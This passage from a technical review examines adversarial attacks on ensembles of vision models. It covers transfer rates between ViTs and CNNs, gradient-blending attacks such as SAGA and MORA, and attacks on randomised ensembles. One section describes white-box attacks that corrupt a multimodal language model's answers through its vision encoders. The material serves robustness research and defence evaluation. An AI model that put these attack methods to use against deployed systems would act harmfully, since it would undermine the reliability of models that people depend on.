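| Hybrid ViT | 39.6% | 58.1% | 51.5% | 98.3% | 61.0% | 26.7% |
| BiT-50x1 | 4.5% | 10.9% | 5.7% | 4.7% | 100.0% | 7.0% |
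| ResNet-56 | 6.6% | 9.0% | 5.3% | 9.7% | 22.5% | 85.9% |

(The running text of the paper swaps sources and targets at one point. The caption, the examples the paper discusses and the supplement all put the sources in the rows.)

The study became influential because it found that attacks transferred from ViT-B-16 to ViT-L-16 88.9% of the time, but from BiT-50x1 to ViT-L-16 only 5.7% of the time. Mahmood and colleagues conclude that attacks usually transfer within a family and usually fail between families, though they add that this doesn't always hold. On ImageNet, for instance, attacks transferred between the two BiT models only 24.9% and 28.0% of the time.

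The exceptions suggest that "family" is too coarse a category. Attacks on the three pure ViTs fooled the hybrid ViT less often than they fooled BiT-50x1, which has no self-attention. BiT-50x1 and ResNet-56 are both CNNs, yet attacks transferred between them only 7.0% of the time in one direction and 22.5% in the other. Pretraining may explain part of this, since the ViTs and the BiT models were trained on ImageNet-21K and the ResNets were not. It can't explain everything, because attacks on BiT-50x1 rarely fooled the ViTs either.

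How a ViT divides an image into patches also seems to affect how often attacks transfer. ViT-B-16 and ViT-L-16 differ in depth but use the same patch size, and attacks transferred between them 78% of the time in one direction and 89% in the other. Attacks transferred from ViT-B-16 to ViT-B-32, which has the same depth but larger patches, only 57% of the time. On ImageNet, Mahmood and colleagues tested two versions of ViT-L-16, one for images 224 pixels wide and one for images 512 pixels wide. Attacks on the 224-pixel version fooled the 512-pixel version 64.5% of the time, and the rate in the other direction was 43.4%. Both versions use 16-pixel patches, but the larger image is divided into 1,024 patches instead of 196, so each patch covers a smaller part of the scene. Attacks on ViT-B-16, which also takes 224-pixel images, fooled the 512-pixel ViT-L-16 39.6% of the time, less often than they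 fooled the CNN ResNet-50 (44.0%). Resizing the adversarial noise from one resolution to the other probably weakens it too.

### Why one direction is easier than the other

Attacks on ViT-L-16 fooled BiT-50x1 42.5% of the time, but attacks on BiT-50x1 fooled ViT-L-16 only 5.7% of the time. The gap appears with FGSM, PGD and MIM, on all three datasets, and in every pairing of a ViT with a BiT model.

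Gradient similarity alone can't explain this asymmetry, since the cosine between two gradients is the same in both directions, but a difference in how easily each model's score crosses its decision boundary could. For example, suppose two linear models have gradients with a cosine of 0.5, and the budget limits the Euclidean length of the change. A direct attack can lower model A's score by 4 times the distance to its boundary, and model B's by 1.5 times. Noise made against one model lowers the other's score by half as much as a direct attack would. Noise made against B therefore lowers A's score by twice the distance to its boundary, while noise made against A lowers B's by only 0.75 times the distance, so the attack transfers only from B to A. Mahmood and colleagues didn't compare these distances for their pairs, so this is only a possible explanation.

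*Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports the same direction for two black-box attacks, whose examples transferred better from ViTs to CNNs than the other way. It suggests that the noise mostly disturbs local features, such as fine texture, to which ViTs are less sensitive. If that were the main cause, the direction should be the same for every CNN, but Mahmood and colleagues found the reverse for the two ResNets on CIFAR-100. Attacks on the ResNets fooled the ViTs 15% to 25% of the time, while attacks on the ViTs fooled the ResNets only 7% to 15% of the time. All eight pairs showed this direction, contrary to the pattern on CIFAR-10.

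In their supplement, Mahmood and colleagues take one image per dataset and plot which label each model gives as the image moves along the model's own gradient and along a random direction at right angles to it. The plots look alike within a model family and quite different between families, and they conjecture that this reflects the low transfer between families. The plots don't explain why attacks transfer more easily one way than the other, because the difference between two models' plots is the same whichever model the attack was made against. A model that is sensitive to small disturbances also isn't necessarily easy to fool with noise made against another model. The plots show ResNets changing their label after very small disturbances, but on CIFAR-10, noise made against the pure ViTs fooled the ResNets in at most a fifth of cases.

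### Later measurements

Later studies mostly confirm high transfer among similar ViTs, but they weaken the idea that convolution and attention form a natural barrier.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) found that attacks made on CNNs transferred less to transformers than to any other type of model tested. Among transformers, patch size affected transfer more than model size did, and transfer between models with the same patch size was extremely high. This agrees with the CIFAR figures above. Attacks also transferred more between the original ViTs and DeiT, a close relative, than between either of them and Swin, a transformer that applies attention within small windows. The source model's patch size made no consistent difference when the target was a CNN.

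*Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness* also reports that transfer within a family falls as the models get larger. A large ViT may therefore be somewhat harder to fool with attacks made on a small one, but attacks made on a 12-layer ViT still succeeded 88.9% of the time against a 24-layer ViT.

*BlackboxBench* (2023), which tested ResNet, ViT, Swin and ConvNeXt models, most clearly challenges the idea of a barrier between CNNs and transformers. Attacks transferred well between Swin and ConvNeXt, although Swin uses attention and ConvNeXt is purely convolutional. ConvNeXt's designers borrowed many choices from transformers, and Swin's borrowed locality from CNNs. ResNet had the most transfer with ConvNeXt, the other CNN. Both the basic mechanism and the design details therefore seem to affect transfer. Pairing a Swin model with a ConvNeXt may give much less protection than the figures for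 ViT and BiT suggest.

The highest rates come from medical imaging. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports that attacks made on one ViT fooled other ViTs 91.1% to 93.4% of the time, compared with 72% to 82.4% among CNNs. It also reports that the rate among ViTs stayed above 91% whatever the perturbation budget, which is odd because smaller perturbations should normally fool fewer models. Perhaps even the smallest budget was more than enough to fool most of them, or perhaps the count includes images the models already got wrong. The comparison with CNNs is useful, but the absolute rates may not hold for other tasks.

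### Robust models as sources of attacks

Adversarial training makes a model harder to fool. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) tested how it affects attacks made using that model. They adversarially trained 36 architectures and compared them with ordinary versions. The main test used four small architectures as sources (three CNNs and ViT-Tiny) and eight large ones as targets (seven CNNs and ViT-Base), each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. They altered 2,000 ImageNet photographs by up to 16 brightness steps out of 255, using an attack designed to transfer between architectures. The table shows the targets' average accuracy, so a lower figure means a more effective attack. The last row averages the clean accuracies they list for each target.

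| Source of the attack | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |
| No attack | 64.3% | 78.3% |

The adversarially trained targets kept about three quarters of their clean accuracy against attacks from ordinary models, but about a fifth against attacks from other adversarially trained models. Ordinary targets also did somewhat worse when the attacks came from adversarially trained models.

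Awad and colleagues attribute this to the features the models use. They mapped which pixels most influenced the answers of two versions of one CNN. For a photograph of an ostrich, the adversarially trained version relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied more on feather texture and patches of background. If adversarial training makes many models rely on the same parts of an object, noise that disrupts those parts will impair all of them. This explanation is plausible, but a few example images can't establish it.

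The evidence for ViTs is thinner because the study included only one small and one large ViT. Attacks generated on the adversarially trained ViT-Tiny reduced the adversarially trained ViT-Base's accuracy to 6.9% in the full results, though the running text gives 11.95%. Against an ordinary ViT-Base, attacks from the adversarially trained ViT-Tiny were slightly less effective than those from the ordinary ViT-Tiny, leaving 39.5% accuracy instead of 33.9%. The most effective attacks on the ordinary ViT-Base came from an adversarially trained CNN, EfficientNet-B0, and left 29.7% accuracy, so an attacker doesn't necessarily need a ViT to fool one.

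The averages also put a lower bound on how often the models fail together, because all the targets were tested on the same altered images. With the adversarially trained EfficientNet-B0 as the source, the accuracies of the eight adversarially trained targets add up to 67.5%, so on average 0.675 of the eight models classified an image correctly. If four or more were right on a share $p$ of the images, the average would be at least $4p$, so $p$ can't exceed 17%. Five or more of the eight models were therefore wrong on at least 83% of the images. The same calculation for ordinary models, with the ordinary EfficientNet-B0 as the source, gives at least 54%. These figures show that an attacker with no access to any target can produce single images that many of the models get wrong. They aren't success rates against a vote, because they include images that the models got wrong before the attack,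 and the wrong labels may differ.

Awad and colleagues trained their robust models against changes of up to 2 brightness steps but tested them with 16. At that size the defence has little chance even against a direct attack, so the results don't show whether attacks would carry over between robust models so often within the range used in training.

### Diversity on ordinary errors

Safety engineers usually want diverse models for a different reason: rain, blur or a poor sensor might confuse one design but not another. Filipiuk and Singh (2022), at the chip maker NVIDIA, tested this in *Exploring Diversity in Neural Architectures for Safety*. They took two ViTs, two ConvNeXts and two MLP-Mixers (which use neither convolution nor attention), averaged the probabilities of every possible pair, and measured accuracy on ImageNet photographs, both clean and with artificial blur, noise and weather.

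Pairs of one ViT and one ConvNeXt did best overall. On the original photographs, the smaller ConvNeXt gained more from being paired with the smaller ViT than with the larger ConvNeXt, even though the larger ConvNeXt was more accurate than the ViT. Mixing architectures helped because ViTs coped better with strong blur and CNNs coped better with low contrast, so a mixed pair did reasonably well on both.

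One of their measures is error consistency, which compares how often two models are right or wrong together with how often that would happen by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},\qquad c_{\text{exp}}=a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2).$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the models' accuracies, and $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong. A $\kappa$ of 0 means their errors coincide no more than chance predicts, and 1 means they always coincide. Two independent models with 80% accuracy would match on 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of images. If they match on 90%, $\kappa$ is 0.22/0.32, or about 0.69, and both are wrong on 15% of images, compared with 4% if they were independent.

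A low $\kappa$ on photographs is weak evidence about how an attack would affect two models, because nobody chose the blur to fool them. Filipiuk and Singh ran no attacks, and they warn that their measures describe only the inputs tested and can mislead when one model is much less accurate than the other. They cite an earlier finding that attacked images lowered the accuracy of a model with another architecture by only a few percentage points. The 42.5% transfer from ViT-L-16 to BiT-50x1 suggests that this finding does not hold generally, and an attack that blends the gradients of a ViT and a BiT model is even more effective against the pair.

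Computing $\kappa$ on the attacked images doesn't solve the problem, because error consistency can't detect shared weakness when a white-box attack succeeds on every image, which is the case where it matters most. The source's accuracy $a_1$ is then 0, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ becomes $1-a_2$. The models match only when the target is also wrong, so their observed agreement is also $1-a_2$. As long as the target gets at least one image right, $\kappa$ is exactly 0, whether the transfer rate is 6% or 89%. If the target gets every image wrong, the formula divides zero by zero.

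### Counting the attacks that break a pool

Transfer rates describe pairs of models, so they don't determine how often an attack defeats a vote by the whole group. Suppose an attack on one of six members always fools that member and fools each of the other five on 30% of images. To win a plurality vote, it must fool three more members on the same image. That happens on 30% of images if the five fail on exactly the same ones, and on 16% if they fail independently. Depending on how the failures overlap, the figure could be anywhere from 0% to 50%.

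Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues measure whole groups by the number of attacks needed to fool a chosen share of a pool, which they divide by the size of the pool to get its systemic adversarial robustness (SAR). Let $C(x')$ be the set of models that the altered image $x'$ fools, $M$ the number of models and $1-\delta$ the chosen share. Then

$$\mathrm{SAR}_{1-\delta}=\frac{k^*}{M},$$

where $k^*$ is the smallest number of altered versions of the image, all within the budget, whose sets $C(x')$ together contain at least $(1-\delta)M$ different models. If no such number exists, SAR is 1. A low value means that a few attacks break most of the pool. The lowest possible value is $1/M$, which is 0.17 for six models and 0.05 for twenty, so it's risky to compare pools of different sizes.

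In a hypothetical pool of six models, A to F, only three kinds of noise work. One fools A, B and C, another fools D, E and F, and a third fools A, B, D and E. No single kind fools all six models, but the first two together do, so the minimum needed is two and the pool's SAR is 2/6, or 0.33.

Nobody can check every collection of possible images, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate the number greedily. For image classifiers, they run PGD on the average loss of all the models, record which ones it fools, and repeat the attack on the rest until they have fooled the chosen share of models. If the joint attack fools none of the remaining models, they attack one on its own. In the example, a perfect version of this procedure starts with the noise that fools four models. It then adds one image for C and another for F, so it returns three images instead of two and estimates SAR at 0.5.

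They prove that the greedy count $\hat k$ can't exceed the true minimum $k^*$ by too much:

$$k^*\le\hat k\le\left(1+\frac{\ln\tau}{\alpha}\right)k^*.$$

Here $\tau$ is the number of models to fool, and $\alpha$ describes the quality of the attack. At every step, the attack must fool at least $\alpha$ times as many of the remaining models as the best possible image would. With a perfect attack, $\alpha=1$, and the limit in the example is $(1+\ln 6)\times 2$, or about 5.6. With $\alpha=0.5$, the limit is about 9.2, which is too high to be informative for a pool of six models.

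The bound covers only the error from choosing images greedily. It doesn't protect against a weak attack, because $\alpha$ is unknown, and guaranteeing any positive value would require solving a problem with no known efficient method, even for a single model. A weak attack may need more images and so make a pool look more diverse than it is. PGD on the average loss may also favour an image that greatly raises a few models' losses over one that narrowly fools many models.

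The handwritten-digit experiments described earlier used this procedure. Each of the three pools had 20 small networks. The two less varied pools contained only perceptrons with one hidden layer of 256 units, while the most varied pool combined 16 CNNs of several designs with four perceptrons. A model counted as fooled when the attack changed the answer it had given on the clean image. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a budget of 0.05, the most varied pool had a substantially higher SAR than the other two, and it kept its lead at larger budgets. However, only that pool contained CNNs, so its lead may partly reflect their individual strength.

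The experiment with a shared teacher is less open to this objection because it follows the same 20 models over time. Their common weakness grew while the success rate of attacks on individual models barely changed, so testing the students one at a time would not have revealed this growth. But the students shared their new training images as well as the teacher that labelled them. The experiment compared them with the same models before this training, not with models trained on the same images with human labels, so part of the effect may come from the shared images rather than the teacher.

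None of these image classifiers was a transformer, although the language models in the same study, which are transformers, showed the same general pattern.

SAR is suitable when many separate systems each run one model and an attacker can send each a different input. A vote combines the members' answers to a single input, so fooling three members with one image and the other three with another doesn't produce a wrong majority. In the six-model example, the noise that fools A, B, D and E defeats a plurality vote if all four give the same wrong label. If that noise didn't exist, an attacker would still need two images to fool the whole pool, so SAR would still be 0.33, but no single image could do better than a tie in the vote.

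The measure distinguishes the two cases if the chosen share is four of six, because the first pool then needs one image and the second needs two. But the greedy estimate is a poor test of a vote. Its first attack targets all six models, whereas an attacker would target the four that are easiest to fool together. It also counts any changed answer, whether or not the fooled models agree on a wrong label.

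## Attack experiments with full access to every member

The transfer rates above come from attacks aimed at a single model. An attacker who has every member's weights can target all the members together, so low transfer between them is a poor guide to the ensemble's security against such an attacker. Mahmood and colleagues demonstrate this with a system that picks one of two ImageNet models at random for each image. The models are the version of ViT-L-16 for 512-pixel images and BiT-152x4, a large CNN.

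A white-box MIM attack on the ViT fools it on every image, but the altered images fool the CNN only 26.3% of the time. Each model handles half of the images on average, so the attack appears to succeed (100% + 26.3%)/2 = 63.15% of the time, which leaves a robust accuracy of 36.85%. The ViT alone would have had 0%, so adding the CNN seems to help even though it has no defence of its own.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes an attacker who has both sets of weights and uses only one set. An attack that also uses the CNN's gradient can be much more effective.

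### Blending the members' gradients

Mahmood and colleagues built such an attack, the Self-Attention Gradient Attack (SAGA). Like PGD, it moves every pixel value by a small step $\alpha$ at a time, but it takes the direction from a blend of all the members' gradients:

$$x^{t+1} = x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(G), \qquad G=\sum_{k\in K}w_k\,g_k+\sum_{v\in V}w_v\left(\phi_v\odot g_v\right).$$

$K$ is the set of CNNs in the ensemble and $V$ is the set of ViTs. Each $g$ is the gradient of one member's loss at the current image $x^t$, and each $w$ is the weight the attacker chooses for that member. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Since the attack uses only the sign of $G$, only the ratio between the weights matters. With one CNN and no ViTs, SAGA reduces to PGD without a random start.

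The extra factor $\phi_v$ is a map of how much each part of the image contributes to the ViT's answer. It comes from a method called attention rollout:

$$\phi_v=\left(\prod_{l=1}^{n_l}\left(0.5\,\overline{W}_l+0.5\,I\right)\right)\odot x.$$

Here $\overline{W}_l$ is the attention matrix of layer $l$, averaged over its heads, $n_l$ is the number of layers, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Each layer adds its result to the incoming token, and $I$ accounts for the part of the token that passes through unchanged. Multiplying the layers' matrices together estimates how much of each original patch reaches each final token.

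Take just two tokens. In each layer, the first gives 60% of its attention to itself and 40% to the second, and the second gives 20% to the first and 80% to itself. Mixing in the identity matrix changes these shares to 80% and 20% for the first token, and to 10% and 90% for the second. After two such layers, the first token holds 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 66% of its own original content and 34% of the second's. (The formula leaves out a step, since the rollout has one entry per pair of tokens and the image has one per pixel. Presumably an implementation takes the class token's row and spreads each patch's number over its pixels.)

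Despite the attack's name, the attention map only changes how much weight the ViT's gradient gets in each part of the image. Attention weights are positive and pixel values run from 0 to 1, so no entry of $\phi_v$ is negative, and multiplying by it can't reverse the sign of any entry in the ViT's gradient. Against a single ViT, the map would therefore change almost nothing, because the attack uses only the signs. In a blend with a CNN, the ViT's gradient is more likely to set the direction where the ViT attends strongly, and the CNN's where it attends weakly.

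### What the success rates count

SAGA had a success rate of 74.0% on CIFAR-10, 84.4% on CIFAR-100 and 91.8% on ImageNet against pairs of one ViT and one BiT model. Each test used 1,000 images that the models had classified correctly. Mahmood and colleagues also tested two simpler attacks, and SAGA did better than both on all three datasets. The "basic" attack adds the members' gradients without weights or attention maps. "Single MIM" attacks only the member whose adversarial images transfer best. Because the basic attack omits both the weights and the attention maps, the comparison can't separate their effects.

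The success rates for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are 100% minus the members' average robust accuracy, which a table in the paper's supplemental material lists alongside each member's own. This is the right measure for a system that picks a member at random, but it doesn't give the share of images that both members get wrong. The last column below gives the limits that the separate accuracies put on that share. If the ViT is wrong on 72.7% of images and the CNN on 75.3%, both are wrong on at least 48.0% and at most 72.7%.

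| Pair | Weights (ViT, CNN) | ViT still right | CNN still right | Average | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT and BiT, CIFAR-10 | 0.5, 0.5 | 94.9% | 0.1% | 47.5% | 5.0–5.1% |
| ViT and BiT, CIFAR-10 | 0.9998, 0.0002 | 27.3% | 24.7% | 26.0% | 48.0–72.7% |
| ViT and ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.5, 0.5 | 7.3% | 38.3% | 22.8% | 54.4–61.7% |
| ViT and ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.01, 0.99 | 15.1% | 14.8% | 15.0% | 70.1–84.9% |
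| ViT and BiT, CIFAR-100 | 0.5, 0.5 | 3.7% | 48.9% | 26.3% | 47.4–51.1% |
| ViT and BiT, CIFAR-100 | 0.9985, 0.0015 | 16.7% | 14.5% | 15.6% | 68.8–83.3% |
| ViT and BiT, ImageNet | 0.5, 0.5 | 56.7% | 0.2% | 28.5% | 43.1–43.3% |
| ViT and BiT, ImageNet | 0.99, 0.01 | 13.3% | 12.0% | 12.7% | 74.7–86.7% |

The ImageNet figures are inconsistent. An average of 12.7% means a success rate of 87.3%, but the paper gives 91.8%. Both are far above the 63.15% expected from the transfer rate, so the conclusion holds whichever is right.

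On CIFAR-10, SAGA gains much less over a single-model attack. MIM fools ViT-L-16 on 94.1% of images, and the highest measured transfer rate from ViT-L-16 to BiT-101x3 is 44.7%. The average of these two rates is about 69%, only five points below SAGA's 74.0%. The evidence against trusting low transfer rates is strongest where single-model attacks transferred poorly.

The attack was also untargeted, so the two members may give different wrong labels. This doesn't matter when the ensemble picks a member at random, but it would if the ensemble required unanimity and rejected inputs on which the members disagreed. The rates don't measure how often the wrong labels agreed.

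### When one gradient drowns out the others

The rows with equal weights show why blending the two models' gradients is difficult. Against the ViT and BiT pair on CIFAR-10, equal weights fooled BiT, the CNN, on 99.9% of the images but the ViT on only 5.1%, so this was effectively an attack on one model. SAGA worked on both only when the ViT's gradient got about 5,000 times the weight of the CNN's.

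This can happen because the attack adds the gradients before it takes the sign. Suppose that for one pixel value the CNN's gradient is 1 and the ViT's is −0.001. With equal weights, the sum is positive and the pixel moves in the direction that harms the CNN. With weights of 0.0002 and 0.9998, the sum is about −0.0008 and the pixel moves the other way. If the CNN's gradient is a thousand times larger everywhere, the ViT's has almost no effect on the noise unless the weights correct for the difference.

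According to the supplement, noise made with the ViT's gradient alone often doesn't fool the CNN, which is a reason to keep the CNN in the attack even though its weight is only 0.0002.

The best weights depend on the pair. Against the ViT and ResNet on CIFAR-10, the ViT's gradient dominated, and the best weights favoured the ResNet by 99 to 1. In the CIFAR-100 rows, moving almost all the weight to the ViT raised the ViT's reported accuracy and lowered the CNN's, which is the opposite of what should happen. Perhaps the two accuracies in the equal-weight row were swapped.

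Fixed weights can correct for a constant difference in scale between two networks, but the difference also changes during the attack. With the usual training loss, $L=-\log p$, the gradient with respect to the true class's score is $p-1$, where $p$ is the probability that the member gives to the true class. A member that is still right with $p=0.999$ contributes a gradient of size 0.001, while one that the attack has already fooled, with $p=0.01$, contributes 0.99. The summed gradient therefore comes almost entirely from the member that is already wrong, so the attack makes little progress on the one it still has to fool.

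### Weights that change as the attack runs

In *MORA* (2022), Yu, Gao and Xu found that published claims about ensemble defences had been inflated. They tested methods that train the members to have different weaknesses, so that attacks don't transfer between them. Strong attacks designed for single networks did poorly against these ensembles, often because of limitations in the attacks rather than the strength of the defences.

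They identify two causes, the fusion rule and the diversity training. The ensembles averaged their members' probabilities, and a probability near 0 or 1 hardly responds to small changes in the input. With two classes, the slope of the probability with respect to the score is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for a member that outputs 0.5 and about 0.001 for one that outputs 0.999. An attack on the averaged output therefore gets almost no gradient from a confident member, even when that member isn't robust. Diversity training adds to the problem because if the members' gradients point in different directions, they partly cancel when summed, and what remains may be small or may not help against any member.

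MORA (short for "model-reweighing attack") adjusts the weight of each member's gradient at every step. It uses the ensemble's response to a change in a member's output to estimate how easy that member is to attack, then sets the weight accordingly. It also uses several existing techniques, such as momentum and a schedule of step sizes. Mahmood and colleagues instead treated the weights in SAGA as settings to tune for each pair of models, though they note that an attacker could optimise them too.

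Yu and colleagues ran it against three fusion rules: averaging probabilities, voting, and adding the members' raw scores before the softmax. A vote has no useful gradient, so they replaced each member's vote with $\mathrm{softmax}(z/0.1)$, where $z$ is the member's raw scores. This is close to a vote but still changes smoothly with the pixels. If a member's top two scores are 2.0 and 1.5, the ordinary softmax gives the leading class 62% against 38%, but dividing the scores by 0.1 first gives it 99.3%.

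MORA reduced the robust accuracy of most of the ensemble defences to zero or close to it, within a budget of 0.02 on CIFAR-10 (about 5 brightness levels out of 255) and 0.01 on CIFAR-100. Every recent defence that Yu and colleagues examined was less robust than its developers had reported. MORA also needed far fewer steps than the competing attacks, sometimes by orders of magnitude. Any attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack may exist, and the earlier limits for these ensembles were much too high.

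When an ensemble added the raw scores of its eight members, MORA could make the combined answer wrong while most members were still right. Raw scores have no upper limit, so one member can outweigh the rest even more easily than under averaging. An attack that tries to fool as many members as possible can miss this way of fooling the ensemble, and it can also fool most members without making the combined answer wrong.

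### Vision encoders that share one language model

Fusing features instead of answers gives a single weak member even more influence. A multimodal language model, which answers questions about images, contains a vision encoder that turns the image into vectors as input for the language model. Some designs use two encoders in the hope that each captures what the other misses. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tested whether a robust encoder protects a fragile one in such a pair.

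The experiments used LLaVA, an open design for multimodal models, and combined encoders that differed widely in their resistance to attack. CLIP is a standard ViT encoder trained on images and their captions, with no defence. FARE is a version of CLIP that was adversarially trained while keeping its features close to the original ones. AdvXL-G and AdvXL-H were adversarially trained on a much larger scale, first on images and text from the web and then on ImageNet. For each single encoder or pair, the whole system was fine-tuned on ordinary multimodal tasks.

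The attacker had full access and ran Auto-PGD, a form of PGD that sets its own step size, for 100 steps. The attack changed the image to raise the language model's loss for a correct caption or answer. A stronger version used several correct captions per image and tried again on images where earlier attempts had failed. The table gives CIDEr scores for captions of images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. CIDEr compares a caption with captions written by people, and higher scores are better.

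| Encoders | No attack | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 8/255, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 126.5 | 12.4 | 8.4 | 2.4 |
| FARE | 117.9 | 61.1 | 46.7 | 18.0 |
| AdvXL-H | 108.4 | 93.8 | 72.7 | 43.9 |
| AdvXL-G | 110.4 | 93.2 | 75.6 | 47.1 |
| AdvXL-G and CLIP | 125.9 | 18.1 | 10.9 | – |
| AdvXL-G and FARE | 116.8 | 64.8 | 49.3 | 19.7 |
| AdvXL-G and AdvXL-H | 108.9 | 94.4 | 77.1 | 48.2 |

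Adding CLIP to AdvXL-G raised the score on clean images from 110.4 to 125.9 but cut the score under attack from 75.6 to 10.9. Malik and colleagues conclude that the least robust encoder limits the robustness of the combined model. Under attack, the pairs do score close to their less robust encoder, but its score isn't an exact limit. On COCO, the pairs score slightly above it. On VQAv2, a set of questions about images, AdvXL-G with CLIP answered 30.2% correctly at the largest attack budget, less than CLIP alone (33.8%) or AdvXL-G alone (41.3%).

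Transfer rates would not have predicted that CLIP and AdvXL-G would fail as a pair, because attacks on CLIP barely affected AdvXL-G. When Malik and colleagues made attacks on a system with CLIP and gave the images to one with AdvXL-G, the captions scored 109.8 even at the largest budget, almost the same as on clean images. The attacker could make the pair fail without fooling both encoders.

A linear example shows how this could happen. Suppose two encoders each add 4 points to the score for the right answer, and the model answers correctly as long as the total is positive. If an attacker can lower the fragile encoder's contribution by 20 points and the robust encoder's by only 1, the total falls from 8 to −13, although the robust encoder still favours the right answer. Nothing limits how much one encoder's features can change the total, whereas in a vote each member counts once however far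 its features have moved.

Ordinary training may make the problem worse. Training on clean images doesn't penalize a language model for relying on a fragile encoder, and it rewards that reliance if the fragile encoder is the more informative one. The clean scores suggest that this happened, since both mixed pairs came within about 1 point of CLIP or FARE alone and scored well above AdvXL-G alone.

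A test of whether the models report objects that aren't in the image also suggests that the pair follows its CLIP-type encoder, even when that encoder is the worse of the two. AdvXL-G did better than FARE, the CLIP-type encoder, with a higher F1 score (82.4 against 77.1), but the pair scored 78.7, closer to FARE. In every mixed pair, the encoder that the language model seemed to rely on was also the more fragile one, so these experiments can't separate the effect of reliance from the effect of fragility. A system trained to rely mainly on the robust encoder might resist attacks better, though it would probably lose some accuracy on clean images.

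Voting avoids this weakness only with three or more members, since two that disagree produce a tie. Suppose attacks on five members, one at a time, need budgets of 1, 2, 6, 8 and 8 brightness steps. To win the vote with a single image, an attacker must fool three members, and no three fail below 6 steps. The vote is therefore at least as strong as its third-weakest member, while a shared head could fail at 1 or 2 steps if it relies on its weakest members.

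### Attacks on a random choice of member

Mahmood and colleagues' system picks a member at random, which gives the attacker a different goal. If the system picks member $i$ with probability $p_i$, the chance of a wrong answer on the altered image $x+\delta$ is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,\mathbf{1}\left[f_i(x+\delta)\neq y\right],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if member $f_i$ gives anything but the true label $y$. The attacker wants to fool the members with the largest total probability, and gains nothing from making a fooled member more wrong.

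Choosing a member at random gives only limited protection. If a white-box attack can fool any one member on every image, the attacker can target the member that the system uses most. When all $M$ members are equally likely to be chosen, robust accuracy is therefore at most $1-1/M$, which is 50% for two members and 83% for six. An ensemble reaches this limit only if no adversarial image fools two members at once.

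A common way to attack a randomised system is to run PGD on the expected loss, the average over all possible draws. When the system has only a few members, the attacker can compute this average exactly. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, argue that this method is badly suited to random choice among a few classifiers and can make a weak ensemble look robust.

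For example, a system might have two linear members with gradients of length 1, and the noise might be limited to a Euclidean length of 1. Each member fails if its score falls by 0.8, and the directions that harm them most are 120° apart. An attacker who follows the average of these directions moves at 60° to each, so each score falls by cos 60° = 0.5 and neither member fails. An attacker who targets only one member lowers its score by 1 and fools the system half the time. Testing with only the average attack would give a robust accuracy of 100%, when the true figure is 50%.

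Their alternative, Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers (ARC), takes the members one at a time. In its simplest version, for linear classifiers with two classes, it computes for each member a new candidate for the noise:

$$\hat\delta=\gamma\left(\delta+\beta g\right).$$

Here $\delta$ is the noise so far and $g$ is the most effective direction against the current member. ARC sets $\beta$ large enough for the candidate to fool that member, if the budget allows it, and $\gamma$ scales the result back to the full budget. ARC keeps the candidate only if the ensemble's average accuracy on the image doesn't go up, so it never trades members it has already fooled for members with a smaller combined probability of being selected.

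Suppose instead that the two directions are at right angles, and each member fails once its score falls by 0.6. ARC first uses the whole budget on member A, whose score falls by 1. It can then set $\beta=0.75$ and $\gamma=0.8$ for member B, which lowers A's score by 0.8 and B's by 0.6. Both members fail, so the system is wrong whichever one it picks. Deep networks have curved decision boundaries, so ARC estimates the direction to each member's boundary and repeats the process with adaptive step sizes.

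A follow-up, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), compared attacks on CIFAR-10 ensembles that pick each member with equal probability. Across several network designs and training methods, ARC-R, a revised version of ARC, was a better test of robustness than the original and than versions of PGD, FGSM and another standard attack adapted to random choice. Like the MORA results, these findings suggest that tests that simply average the members' losses or gradients overstate an ensemble's robustness.

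### Choosing the odds

A defender can also choose how likely each member is to be picked. We can treat this as a game in which the defender picks a member and the attacker picks an attack, each without knowing the other's choice. Either side can use a mixed strategy, which means choosing among its options with fixed probabilities. The payoff table gives the share of images on which each attack succeeds against each member, and we can fill it in with the figures Mahmood and colleagues measured for their ImageNet pair.

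| Attack | System uses the ViT | System uses the CNN |
|---|---|---|
| On the ViT only | 100% | 26.3% |
| On the CNN only | 13.5% | 100% |
| SAGA on both | 86.7% | 88.0% |

If the attacker does not use SAGA, a defender who always uses the same model has a robust accuracy of 0%, because the attacker can target that model. If the defender instead uses the ViT with probability $p$ and the CNN otherwise, an attack on the ViT succeeds with probability $0.263+0.737p$, and an attack on the CNN with probability $1-0.865p$. The defender does best when these are equal, at $p=0.46$. Either attack then succeeds 60.2% of the time, which leaves a robust accuracy of 39.8%. With equal odds, an attack on the ViT would succeed slightly more often, 63.15% of the time.

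SAGA removes most of the benefit of choosing a model at random. It succeeds about equally often against both models, so changing the odds hardly affects it. The defender's best plan is to use the ViT about 82% of the time, which limits the attack's success rate to 86.9%. Random choice is still better than a fixed one, but robust accuracy is only 13.1%, and it would be lower with the paper's 91.8% in place of the supplement's figures. A defender who set the odds using only single-model attacks would have expected three times as much protection.

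In the game, choosing a member at random helps the defender when the attacker can fool any one member but can't fool all of them with the same image. If joint attacks work as well as attacks on one member, the odds of choosing each member no longer matter. If the attacker can compute gradients only for the ViT, the defender should always use the CNN, which limits the attack's success rate to 26.3%.

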